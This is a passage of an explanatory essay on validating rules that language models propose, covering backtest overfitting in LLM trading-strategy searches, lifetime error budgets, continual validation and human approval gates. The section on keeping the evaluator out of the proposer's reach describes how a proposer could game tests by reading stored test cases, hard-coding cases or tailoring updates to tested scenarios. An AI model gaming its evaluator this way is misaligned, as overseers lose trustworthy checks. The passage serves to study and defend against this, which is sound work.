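1. Put the daily profits of all *N* candidates in a table, with one column for each candidate.
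2. Cut the table into 16 blocks of consecutive days.
3. Choose eight blocks, join them and find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio.
4. Rank that candidate among all *N* on the other eight blocks.
5. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The estimate is the share of splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half. If picking the winner is no better than drawing a candidate at random, the share will be around 50 per cent. Bailey and colleagues say it is customary to reject anything above 5 per cent.

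The method uses all the data for both choosing and checking, whereas a single held-out period may be unusually good or bad for one strategy. But it compares only ranks, so a winner can outrank 99 bad strategies and still lose money. If all the candidates are about equally good, the estimated probability of overfitting will be high even though any of them would do. Leaving out strategies that were tried biases the estimate, as does adding hopeless ones to make the winner look better. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability to guide the search, because the search would then overfit to that measure too.

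They recommend including only the final version from each guided search, so a rule that a language model has patched ten times would count once. Gencay's ledger instead includes every version the system tested. Counting every version is safer for the deflated Sharpe ratio, since any of them could have scored best by luck.

### A search that recorded every try

Gencay built a system in which a language model can assemble trading strategies only from registered tools. The model picks features such as a share's past returns or trading volume, combines them and chooses one of several ways to turn the result into a portfolio. Software checks each step and returns an error if, for example, the model selects a feature that doesn't exist. The model writes no code and receives only results from the design years. Later years stay hidden until the search is over.

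The main search covered 453 large US companies, with 2017 to 2021 used for design and 2022 to 2025 held out. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed 100 strategies. A second, smaller search with GPT-4.1 covered 39 funds holding shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, with 2007 to 2016 used for design and 2017 to 2025 held out. The simulations included commissions, spreads, the cost of moving the price and the cost of borrowing shares.

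| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design years | Sharpe ratio, held-out years | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US shares** | | | |
| GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Holding SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |
| **39 funds** | | | |
| GPT-4.1's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Holding all 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | 108% |
| Holding SPY | 0.42 | 0.85 | 249% |
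| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | 23% |

Gencay certifies a strategy if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its held-out ratio is entirely above zero. In the fund test, only the two passive buy-and-hold benchmarks passed, and none of the strategies that a model found did. Random weights earned 23 per cent over nine years, so a profit in held-out years is weak evidence when most markets are rising.

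The two statistical methods detected different failures. In the fund search, the probability of overfitting was 0.80, a warning that Gencay could have acted on before looking at the held-out years. For GPT-4.1's best share strategy, the probability was only 0.01, because the strategy still ranked above the other candidates, most of which lost money, even though its own profit almost disappeared. The warning for this strategy came from its deflated ratio, which was 0.86.

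The share results are weaker evidence against language models than the number of failures suggests. Over four years, the standard error of the ratio is 0.5, so a strategy needs a held-out ratio of about 1 to be certified. SPY, at 0.67, would also have failed. In five shorter repeat searches, GPT-4.1 found similar strategies, with held-out ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 and returns of 26 to 33 per cent. All five failed the deflated test, but four years of data could hardly have shown whether they had any merit. They earned less than holding equal amounts of the same pool of shares, which returned 40.8 per cent. The fall from 1.69 to 0.18 and the losses in the nine-year fund test are more informative.

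The study is also the work of one independent researcher, who built the system, chose the tests and judged the results. Gencay has published the statistical code and search records, so others can check the calculations. Neither model is among the strongest now available, and both could use only price and volume data. Large US shares and popular funds are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, and competitors quickly remove any easy profit. A proposer might do much better with a shop's fraud records, which nobody else has searched, but the shop would still need to count its tries.

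### A planted rule that used tomorrow's prices

Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return as an input, which no real trader could know. The models couldn't choose this input because the system leaves it off their list of tools, so Gencay entered the strategy by hand.

Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the held-out years, and its deflated ratio was 1.00. Gencay states that it also passed the test for backtest overfitting, although the published results give no figure. Both methods estimate how likely it is that luck produced a result, but this result came from future information. Holding back later years didn't help either, because the same information was available in those years. Bailey and colleagues had warned that their method can't detect a backtest that uses data unavailable at the time of the decision.

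A ratio of 35 would make any experienced reader suspicious, but a small leak is more dangerous because it can give a worthless strategy a believable ratio of 1.5. The shop would have such a leak if its stored account records included a "risk" label that staff add after a customer reports fraud. A rule using the label would look excellent on every past week, however strictly the shop corrected for the number of tries. It would fail at the checkout because the label is still blank at that point.

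Preventing leaks therefore needs separate measures. Gencay's list of permitted tools blocks known leaks more reliably than telling the model to avoid future data. It can't block a leak that nobody has noticed, such as a feature marked as safe even though its source revises old values. A language model may also have learned about the test years during training, and a tool list can't remove that knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing on months after their models' training data ended. In Gencay's study, such knowledge would most likely have helped the models, so it can't explain why they failed.

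Published work often doesn't let readers judge the risk. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems and found that only 50 were reported to have been tested on data from after the period used to build them. Some of the other 30 may have been tested this way without it being reported.

### Whether a hypothesis stated in advance deserves a lower bar

The deflated ratio is much less strict for a single hypothesis than for the winner of a search, because a single try involves no selection to correct for and the threshold is zero. Over five years, a strategy tested alone needs an annual ratio of about 0.74 to reach a DSR of 0.95, while the best of Gencay's 102 tries would have needed about 1.95. SPY's results in the design years give a DSR of 0.98 if the fund counts as one choice made in advance, and 0.31 if it counts as the winner of the model's search.

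Two strategies with identical records can therefore deserve different verdicts, because the verdict also depends on the process that produced each record. A process that reports the best of 102 results will regularly report high ratios from worthless strategies, while a process that makes a single attempt rarely will.

This argument works only if the hypothesis really came before the data, and even a researcher who runs no tests usually remembers which markets rose and fell. Gencay entered a personal system for trading gold by weekly rules in the study as a single try. The system gained 34 per cent over the design decade, but it lost 13 per cent in the nine held-out years, while simply holding gold gained 257 per cent. A simpler hypothesis from the same trader, which Gencay wrote down before seeing any results, also lost 13 per cent on the 39 funds. Both failed even with the lower bar. That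 bar may also have been too low for the gold system, because Gencay says the system was developed during the design decade, and the ledger contains no variants that the trader tried and dropped in those years.

A reasoned hypothesis might also deserve more trust because a larger share of such hypotheses may be true. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, studied 156 portfolios based on published predictors of share returns. They estimate that correcting for publication bias reduces the returns by only 12 per cent, and that a t-statistic of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can pass journal review, far below the 3.0 that Harvey and colleagues recommend. They argue that the returns differ too much between predictors to be the product of a search through noise.

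Their estimate concerns how far the original results were exaggerated, but a real predictor can also stop working. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) cites a study of 97 predictors whose returns were 26 per cent lower outside the original data and 58 per cent lower after publication, partly because other investors had begun to use them. The paper's own test used five hand-written types of hypothesis, and a program learned which to act on. Over 34 test periods, the Sharpe ratio was 0.33 and the p-value 0.34. It would take about 37 years of data to show that a ratio of that size was two standard errors above zero.

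The argument for a lower bar holds if someone logged the rule before testing it and the log contains no rivals, whether a person or a machine wrote the rule. A plausible explanation isn't enough to justify a lower bar, because a language model can write one for almost any rule after seeing which rule won. In Gencay's searches, each strategy started from an economic idea such as momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, but the model still had 100 chances to find one that did well by luck.

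### Testing the winner on new cases

Suppose the shop picks the best of 200 rules on stored orders, freezes it and then runs it in shadow mode with a small live trial. Because the new orders played no part in the choice, a worthless rule has an expected saving of zero on them and the usual 5 per cent chance of passing a test at 0.05, so the shop doesn't need to correct for the other 199. The shop also gets a fair estimate of the saving, which the stored orders probably exaggerated even if the rule is good. Many data leaks will also show up at this stage.

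This works for one frozen candidate. If the shop tests the best 20 rules together in the new period and promotes whichever does best, it is searching again. With 20 independent worthless rules, the chance that at least one passes at 0.05 is 64 per cent. A Bonferroni correction for 20 finalists would require each to pass at 0.0025. That is ten times less strict than the 0.00025 needed for all 200, so using old data to discard most of the rules makes the final test easier to pass while keeping it valid.

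Once someone uses the new cases to choose or change a rule, those cases can no longer serve as a fresh test of it. A patched rule therefore needs another period of new cases. If the first finalist fails and the shop tries the second, a worthless rule gets another chance to pass, so the second attempt has to be added to the count of rules tried.

A fresh test is more practical when evidence arrives quickly. The shop's rules disagree on 1,000 orders a week, so the shop can test a frozen candidate in a few weeks, plus the wait for the outcomes. A trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years in shadow mode to be two standard errors above zero. Most investors won't wait that long, so they have to judge the strategy mostly from old prices, and that is when a complete count of the strategies tried matters most.

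## Promoting rules again and again over a system's life

If the shop promotes its candidate, that rule becomes the incumbent and the proposer starts writing rules to beat it. Each later test adds another chance of error. If the shop tests 20 worthless rules over two years, each on fresh orders and at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64 per cent, the same as for 20 finalists tested together. The danger is easier to miss when rules are tested one at a time, because each test is sound on its own.

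A stricter significance level delays wrong approvals but doesn't prevent them. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, calculate that at the 5 per cent level, a wrong approval becomes more likely than not after 14 bad proposals. At the 0.5 per cent level it takes 139, which a machine can write in an afternoon.

Promoting a rule that is exactly as good as the incumbent does little harm. But some of the rules that pass by luck are worse than the incumbent, and every promotion, deserved or not, changes the baseline that the next candidate has to beat.

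### Decline in small steps

Small permitted losses add up when the shop compares each new rule with the last one instead of a fixed reference rule. With a margin of $1,000 a week, 22 promotions that each raised weekly costs by $800 would cancel the $17,100 that the candidate saved, even though each increase was within the margin.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of decline, which they call "bio-creep", in a 2021 paper on approving changes to medical software. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) name that paper as a main forerunner of their own work in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They describe it as presenting automatic approval procedures for medical prediction models that keep changing. The procedures use newly collected data and compare each new version with models already approved. One of the paper's guarantees limits the probability of ever approving a bad version.

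### Noise that moves the baseline

Noisy measurements can produce false progress even when each new rule is required to be better than the last. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in a system that improves the recommendation models of a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Language models propose changes and write the code, and ordinary software trains each changed model and scores it on stored data. If the system accepts a change, later experiments build on it. The paper reports 1,586 completed evaluations over several months.

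They call the danger the "KEEP ratchet". When a worthless change gets a lucky score and the system keeps it, later proposals modify the changed code and have to beat the lucky score. Accepted scores can only go up, so a chart of them looks like progress whether or not the models are improving.

Such a chart can look convincing by chance alone. If 100 versions are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the record will be broken about four times on average. In the shop, the final record would overstate the weekly saving by about $5,800. Measuring the incumbent again, on the same new orders as the candidate, removes the old lucky score from the comparison, but the worthless change stays in the system until someone takes it out.

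At NetEase, engineers choose which changes to A/B test live, and a further review determines which are fully released. Nine of these reviews recorded gains in live tests, so at least some of the progress was probably real.

### One error budget for all future tests

The shop can decide how large a chance it will accept of ever making a false promotion, and divide that chance among all its tests. Call the total δ and set it at 5 per cent. The Bonferroni correction does this for a known number of tests. Usually the shop doesn't know the number, so it needs a series of shares that can go on for ever and still add up to δ. One such series gives test number *k*

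α*ₖ* = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

The shares add up to δ because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1). The sum is therefore (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, and everything between the first and last terms cancels, leaving 1 − 1/(*K* + 1) after *K* tests. The shop has used ten elevenths of its budget after ten tests, and it never uses all of it, however many tests it runs.

| Test number | Significance level | Saving a rule must show after ten weeks |
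|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | $4,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | $5,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | $7,600 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | $10,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | $12,300 |

The required saving rises slowly even though the levels fall quickly. A rule that appeared to save $17,100 a week would pass even as the thousandth candidate. The last rows of the table are rough because they assume chance errors follow a bell curve far into its tail, which is doubtful when an estimate depends on 200 released orders.

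A formal test uses up its share of the budget even if the candidate fails. Sun and colleagues point out that if the shop counted only promotions, the proposer could submit one rule after another at an unchanged level until one passed. Backtests on old data can discard most proposals without using any of the budget, because the shop never opens a formal test for a candidate that fails this preliminary check.

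### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget, in a protocol with five steps:

1. Propose a change and, if desired, screen it on development data.
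2. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the measure of quality, the way of drawing cases and the test.
3. Reserve this test's share of the budget in a permanent record before anyone sees the results.
4. Collect fresh paired results. Promote the candidate if it passes, after checking that both rules are still the ones tested. Otherwise keep the incumbent.
5. Record the result and the share used, even if the test failed or someone interrupted it. The next proposal starts from whichever rule is now in control.

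The test in step 4 can be an anytime-valid one, or an ordinary one with the number of cases fixed beforehand.

Wu and colleagues prove that a system following this protocol will ever promote a candidate that is no better than its incumbent with probability at most δ. The proof requires each test to pass such a candidate with probability at most α*ₖ*, given everything that happened before the test. It then adds up these shares of δ, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. The tests don't have to be independent, so the proposer can use every earlier result when it writes the next rule.

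If the measure of quality also stays the same and nothing except promotions changes the system, then with probability at least 1 − δ every promotion is a real improvement and quality never falls. The theorem doesn't imply that the system will promote any rules, because a system that rejects every candidate also meets the guarantee.

### What the budget achieved in simulations

Wu and colleagues counted false promotions exactly by using a small task whose answers they had worked out in advance. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves, and a setting with seven possible values controls how finely it divides each curve. The best value is the one that gets the most areas right to within a permitted error. Each run started from the same value and went through 40 proposals, each to move it one or two places up or down. Screening compared the current and proposed values on eight randomly drawn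 curves. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs with the looser of two permitted errors.

| Requirement for promotion | Runs with a false promotion | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also pass a test at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also pass a test within the lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Never promote | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

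Screening alone led to a harmful promotion in three runs out of four. The lifetime budget prevented all harmful promotions in 2,000 runs, though their true rate could still be about 0.2 per cent. It needed about nine times as many comparisons as screening alone. Testing every candidate at 5 per cent did just as well with slightly less work, so the budget added nothing here. With the stricter permitted error, screening alone made no false promotions and reached the same final result as the budget with less than a third as many comparisons.

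A second simulation used invented candidates, some better than the incumbent, some worse and 30 per cent exactly as good. This time the budget reduced errors, with false promotions in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when each candidate had to pass a separate 5 per cent test. Those figures are far below 64 per cent because only about 12 of the 40 proposals in a run were exactly as good as the incumbent, screening removed about two thirds of these, and the betting test usually makes fewer errors than its level permits.

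At least 98.7 per cent of this reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were promotions of candidates exactly as good as the incumbent. Most of the errors the budget prevented were therefore harmless. In all four versions of the simulation, the system with the budget needed more data and ended with lower quality than the one without it. Where the largest improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run, against 1.30 without the budget.

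Wu and colleagues also tried the protocol on two attempts to replace an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the incumbent on 25,000 fresh draws from a set of test images, so it replaced the incumbent. The second had looked 0.4 points better on the development images used to select it. On 25,000 new draws, the candidate alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the incumbent stayed. A separate 5 per cent test for each attempt would have led to the same two decisions. The run shows that the steps work together on a real model, but two attempts are too few to show how often the protocol makes mistakes over a system's long life.

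### The price in missed improvements

A good rule is less likely to pass the later it is tested, because later tests use stricter significance levels. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a modest improvement, where each observation is +1 or −1 and the true average is 0.10. With at most 512 observations, their test had a 28.7 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 per cent level, but only a 4.6 per cent chance at the 0.045 per cent level used for the tenth test.

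Their test was weak partly because it bet too large a fraction of its imaginary wealth for an improvement this small. But with so few observations, even the best possible test would detect the improvement only 14.6 per cent of the time at the tenth level, compared with 73.3 per cent at the 5 per cent level.

More data can make up for the stricter threshold that each later test must meet. By the usual formula for 80 per cent power, the tenth test needs about 2.8 times as many cases as a single test at 5 per cent, the hundredth 4.5 times and the thousandth 6.2 times. The shop needed a little over a week of orders for a single test of a rule as good as its candidate, and would need about three weeks if that rule came tenth and about seven if it came thousandth. The same multiples would be impossible for an investor, because a trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need almost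 70 years of prices if it came tenth.

Whether a lifetime limit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false promotion would do. The shop can restore an old rule in a minute, so it might reasonably control the false discovery rate instead and accept that a few of its promotions will be worthless. A lifetime limit makes more sense where one bad rule could do lasting damage. Wu and colleagues argue that even a reversible change can do lasting harm, because later proposals build on it and nobody can recover the resources spent on the wrong path. Their simulations provide little support for a lifetime limit where most mistakes are harmless.

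### When the promotion test itself keeps changing

A machine might also propose changes to the test, such as checking results earlier or adding a second way to pass. Sun and colleagues study systems of this kind, which they call AI analysts. These systems use language models to analyse data and decide whether the evidence supports a claim. One small change can make them unreliable. In an example the paper cites, an analyst had a target false positive rate of 0.10, but replacing its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its estimated rate on one benchmark from 0.082 to 0.780. Combining two valid tests can also push the false positive rate above its limit. In a drug example, each test had a rate near 5 per cent, but using the second whenever the first failed raised the overall rate to 5.87 per cent.

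Their method, continual validation, certifies that each new version keeps its false positive rate low. It doesn't certify that the version is better than the last one. For each proposed update, a separate program called the validator

1. freezes the new version;
2. simulates fresh datasets in which the claim is false, in many different scenarios;
3. runs the new version and a fixed, trusted analysis on the same datasets;
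4. calculates an upper confidence limit for the new version's false positive rate in each scenario;
5. approves the version only if every limit is at most 0.0452.

The confidence level rises with each update, so that the chance of ever approving a bad version stays below 0.5 per cent. The limit is 0.0452 because that leaves room for this risk: 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 = 0.05. The validator doesn't have to divide an update's share of the 0.5 per cent among the scenarios, because a bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario and would have to pass the check in that one.

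Sun and colleagues tested the method on two analysts. One decides whether a generic drug delivers the same exposure in the body as the original, and the other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature after an A/B test. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update meant to make the analyst more useful. The researchers ran every approval method 20 times.

| Requirement for approval | Highest false positive rate, drugs | Runs above 5%, drugs | Highest false positive rate, features | Runs above 5%, features |
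|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 100% | 0.183 | 60% |
| Higher power than the current version | 0.098 | 100% | 0.817 | 95% |
| Continual validation | 0.045 | 0% | 0.044 | 0% |

The second row shows the risk of testing only for improvement. An analyst that launches almost everything will launch nearly every good feature, so its power rises while its false positives go unchecked. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged fraud rules only by the fraud they caught.

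For drugs, the final versions under continual validation had 82 per cent of the power of an ideal selector, which knew each version's error rate and approved every valid improvement. For features, they had 96 per cent. Seeing no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent, so the claim of 0.5 per cent depends on the proof. A simpler method checked every version against one stored set of simulations. For features, it approved no version above the limit and reached 98 per cent of the ideal power. For drugs, it approved a version with an error rate above 5 per cent in a fifth of the runs, each time because the error appeared in a scenario outside the stored set.

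Each check of the drug analyst simulated about 447 million studies in 18 minutes on one graphics processor. This was possible because fixed code, not the language model, computed every decision. The shop could check its own promotion procedure the same way, by simulating many trials in which the candidate is no better than the incumbent and counting how often the procedure promotes the candidate.

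Some changes need no simulation. A new version that only sends more cases to a person can't make more false claims on its own. If the software confines the language model to a fixed set of analyses, the validator can check a rule that makes a claim whenever any of those analyses would. Any way of choosing among the analyses is at least as safe as that rule, so the developer can then replace the model or rewrite its prompt without another check.

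### How the proposer used its refusals

After each decision, Claude Sonnet 5.5 learned whether the validator had approved the update and which scenario had the highest estimated upper limit on error. In one run on the drug analyst, it proposed a European rule that widens the permitted range for drugs whose effects vary a lot within the same person. The validator refused the update, with an upper limit of 0.0600. The model identified the likely cause: errors rise when a drug's variability is close to the point where the wider range begins to apply.

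It then wrote a version that used the wider range but sent studies with variability between 25 and 45 per cent to a person, and this passed with a limit of 0.0375. After two other changes were refused, it narrowed that band to between 28 and 40 per cent, and this version passed with a limit of 0.0452, exactly the permitted maximum. In the last round it made no change and wrote that it saw no safe change left.

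The feature analyst shows a similar pattern. The model proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false positive rate to 0.17. After the validator rejected this, the model wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only for a very small p-value and adjusted the threshold on the final day.

In both cases the model used the feedback to write better rules. The final drug version had an actual false positive rate of 0.043, so it had moved close to the limit without crossing it. But a proposer that can find the limit could also find a gap in the test, and whether it does depends partly on what it can see and change.

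### Keeping the evaluator out of the proposer's reach

The guarantees hold only if the proposer can't alter the process that evaluates its proposals. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the test data, the test's code and the record of the budget in a "protected verification layer". A candidate may change anything outside that layer.

The shop's figures show why each part matters. If the proposer could change the assumed cost of a wrongly blocked sale from $30 to $3, a rule would appear to save money when only one in 100 of the orders it blocked was fraudulent, instead of one in 11. If a restart reset the test number to one, every test would run at the 2.5 per cent level, and testing 28 worthless candidates would more likely than not produce at least one false promotion.

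Access to the test data is the most damaging. Sun and colleagues prove that a proposer who can read a stored set of test cases can write a version that gives the same results as a trusted analysis on those cases and makes the claim in every other case. This version passes exactly when the trusted analysis would, but its false positive rate on new data can be 100 per cent. In the shop, the equivalent is a rule that lists the order numbers of past frauds.

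The proposer may see old test cases if every new test uses cases drawn after the freeze. But a rule written in response to a case must not decide that case. For example, someone could add "allow order 48213" to a good rule. The addition would barely change the average result on new orders, so the rule would pass the test and allow order 48213, however suspicious that order was.

Fresh cases aren't enough if the proposer can tailor its updates to the situations they will cover. The drug scenarios used studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, so Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved well at those sizes and relaxed the analysis at some or all other sizes. The validator approved all four in each of three runs, and the false positive rate at the untested sizes reached 0.098. When the validator also drew random scenarios after each freeze, it refused all four updates. Claude Sonnet 5.5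 didn't write anything like this in the main experiment, where none of the 69 approved drug versions exceeded the limit in any of 300 random scenarios. Adding random scenarios made little difference to the power of the final versions and would protect against a proposer that does exploit gaps in the tests.

In NetEase's system, too, language models can suggest and write changes, but deterministic software runs the jobs, extracts the scores and selects which changes enter the saved code. This software also rejects any change that harms a protected measure, however good the main score.

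*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a more ambitious design from JPMorgan Chase, in which a coding agent can change its prompts, tools and working methods, but not the underlying language model. Each proposed change must pass an anytime-valid statistical test, and the controller writes a certificate that records the decision and the error budget used. The agent writes its own tests to guide its search for a correct program, and the system accepts a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The final grading tests are separate and never guide the search.

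On 52 programming tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs, and they left out the test that approves changes to the agent's tools and methods because it took too long, so the results don't show how well that test prevents bad changes. Sengupta also regards it as an open question whether the statistical guarantees hold when an agent's changes affect the data it is later judged on, since the assumptions behind the proofs then fail.

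### When a promoted rule stops working

A rule can also be better than its predecessor when the shop promotes it and get worse afterwards, because fraudsters may change tactics or the shop may start selling something new. The error budget doesn't protect against this. Wu and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds only if the measure of quality and the mix of cases stay the same, and that giving each new period its own budget doesn't by itself solve the problem.

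The shop can keep checking its promoted rule by moving the old one into shadow mode. The 400 orders a week that only the old rule would block now go through, so the shop learns what happens to them. It doesn't learn the outcomes of the 600 that only the new rule blocks unless it releases some at random. If it releases 5 per cent, or 30 orders a week, and 15 per cent of those are fraudulent, it would lose about $585 a week compared with blocking them all.

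For that money, the shop could notice if fraudsters learned to wait until their accounts were two days old. If the number of frauds among the extra blocked orders fell from 90 a week to 33 and nothing else changed, the new rule would save nothing. Over ten weeks at that lower rate, the shop would find about 17 frauds among the released orders instead of 45, a difference too large to be due to chance.

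The shop can use an anytime-valid test to watch for such a decline, betting imaginary money each week that the old rule is now the better one. But a bet that runs for years becomes slow to react. Suppose the shop starts with $1 and stakes half of what it has each week, and the old rule loses 16 of the first 20 weeks. The dollar shrinks to less than a hundredth of a cent, and the old rule would then have to win 31 weeks in a row to bring it to $20. Eight straight wins would be enough if the shop started again with a new dollar. It could start a new bet every quarter, but the chance of demoting a rule that is still good could then be as much as 20 per cent each year.

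That may be acceptable, because demotion can use a looser standard than promotion if the old rule is familiar and still works. But a needless demotion can break the promise that quality never falls, which assumes that only promotions change the system, and the demoted rule has to pass a new test before it returns. A sudden attack can also do its damage before any weekly test detects it, so the daily cap on newly allowed orders has to limit the loss until someone restores the old rule.

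The shop can also suspend automatic promotion. With a 5 per cent lifetime budget, no more than one such system in 20 should ever make a false promotion. If unused orders from the original test periods show that two promoted rules never saved anything, a false assumption is a more likely explanation than bad luck. For example, the test may have counted linked orders as separate evidence. Until someone finds the fault, people should decide on each promotion.

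### Whether promotions must eventually stop

Feng and colleagues noted that the power to approve good changes declines as a system uses up its error allowance. Eventually, this could block every change. Suppose the shop always tested a rule for ten weeks and counted the weeks it won. Winning all ten gives a p-value of 1/1,024, or 0.098 per cent. The seventh test requires a p-value of no more than 0.05/56, or 0.089 per cent, so from then on no rule could pass, however good it was.

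Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the shares add up to a finite total and the evidence from any one test can favour a candidate only up to a fixed limit, the number of promotions will be finite, even if the proposer keeps finding better rules for ever. The proof doesn't show when the last promotion will come. For tests with 512 observations, like those in the simulation, the upper limit on the expected number of promotions is 0.05 × 2⁵¹², which is far too large to be useful.

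The shop can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for later tests, and the amount needed grows slowly. A perfect record would have to last 18 weeks to pass the hundredth test and 25 weeks to pass the thousandth. The increase hardly matters when the evidence comes from a computer. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, an update that never makes a claim the trusted analysis wouldn't make needs 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario if it is the first proposal and 4,050 if it is the thousandth.

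Starting a new budget each year would also keep promotions going, but the guarantee would then apply to each year separately. With a budget of 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one false promotion in ten years could reach 40 per cent. The shop could reasonably choose this if it re-tested its rules regularly and described the limit as annual rather than lifetime.

A system may also stop changing because the proposer no longer produces good candidates. Wu and colleagues describe a newer analysis, *Safe harness self-evolution* (Cai and colleagues, 2026), that separates this problem from a test too weak to detect a good change. More test data can't help if the proposer has nothing better to offer. The shop could look for the cause by checking the confidence intervals of its rejected candidates. If many include large savings, the tests were too small. If nearly all lie close to zero or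 below it, the shop needs a better proposer.

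## What a human approval gate adds, and when it fails

A candidate rule that passes the shop's tests has saved money on the orders in those tests, at the costs the shop assumed. The shop can still use an approval gate, which requires an authorised person to accept the rule before it proceeds. That person shouldn't repeat the calculations, because software does them better. The gate is worth having only if the person can catch something the tests can't.

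### What the tests leave for a person

The tests assumed that a wrongly blocked sale costs $30. A longer trial could check that figure against what blocked customers spend later, but someone has to question the figure first.

The tests also don't show whether the rule is lawful and fair. A rule against new accounts with two different addresses may mostly affect students, people who have just moved house or carers ordering for a relative. Analysts can compare how often a rule blocks different groups, if the shop knows which customers belong to them, and code can stop a rule from using certain facts. But a person still has to decide which differences the law allows and which the shop is willing to defend.

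A person may also know that conditions are about to change. Suppose the ten-week trial ended in October. In December, three times as many genuine customers might open accounts to send presents. The candidate would then wrongly block 1,530 of them a week instead of 510, and at $30 each the extra 1,020 would turn the saving of $17,100 into a loss of $13,500. Anyone who has worked in the shop over Christmas would expect this rise in new customers, which couldn't be predicted from the trial's log.

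Finally, someone has to be accountable for the rule. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and bad practice in the use of AI. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA holds firms responsible for what their AI tools do to customers and expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand the risks. The FCA found that some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so when a risk emerged, nobody had a clear way to challenge a decision. A named approver solves that problem only if they understand the rule and have the power to refuse or withdraw it.

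### Approving actions, rules or the procedure

The shop could ask a person to approve every action. The candidate rule blocks 1,200 orders a week, so at two minutes each, checking them would take 40 hours, a full-time job. The checker could correct the rule's mistakes about individual customers, but every blocked customer would have to wait.

Approving the rule itself takes one decision, which then applies to all 1,200 blocks a week. The approver can spend a day on it, but a mistake repeats until someone notices. If the proposer writes hundreds of rules, even approving rules may be too much work, unless the earlier tests discard nearly all of them.

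A person can instead approve the procedure for changing rules, as regulators in the United States already do for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if accuracy stays above a stated level. Using the software to look for a different disease would need a new application.

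The shop could write a similar plan that lets the proposer set the candidate rule's age limit anywhere between one and seven days, provided each version passes a test within the shop's error budget and the daily cap stays in place. A rule that used a new fact about customers would go to a person for approval. Because approving the plan means accepting every rule it permits, the approver should first look at the harshest version, which blocks every order with differing addresses from accounts under seven days old, as well as the two-day version that did well in the trial.

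Some designs skip approval for rules that can only block actions. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software agents that write a safety rule after an accident, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The rule takes effect automatically and blocks any later plan that looks likely to cause the same accident. Its direct harm is limited to blocking innocent plans, which may be acceptable for an agent that handles files. That limit would be a poor reason for a shop to skip approval, because all the harm its candidate rule does to genuine customers comes from blocking them.

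### When an agent has to ask

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has made recommendations on when an AI agent should need human approval. It issued a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and the final, non-binding guidance on 15 October.

According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asks firms in its final text to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Infocom, a Greek trade publication, adds that the degree of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is and how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB lets each firm choose its own triggers. TechCentral's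 *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the June draft gave one example, financial transactions above a certain value.

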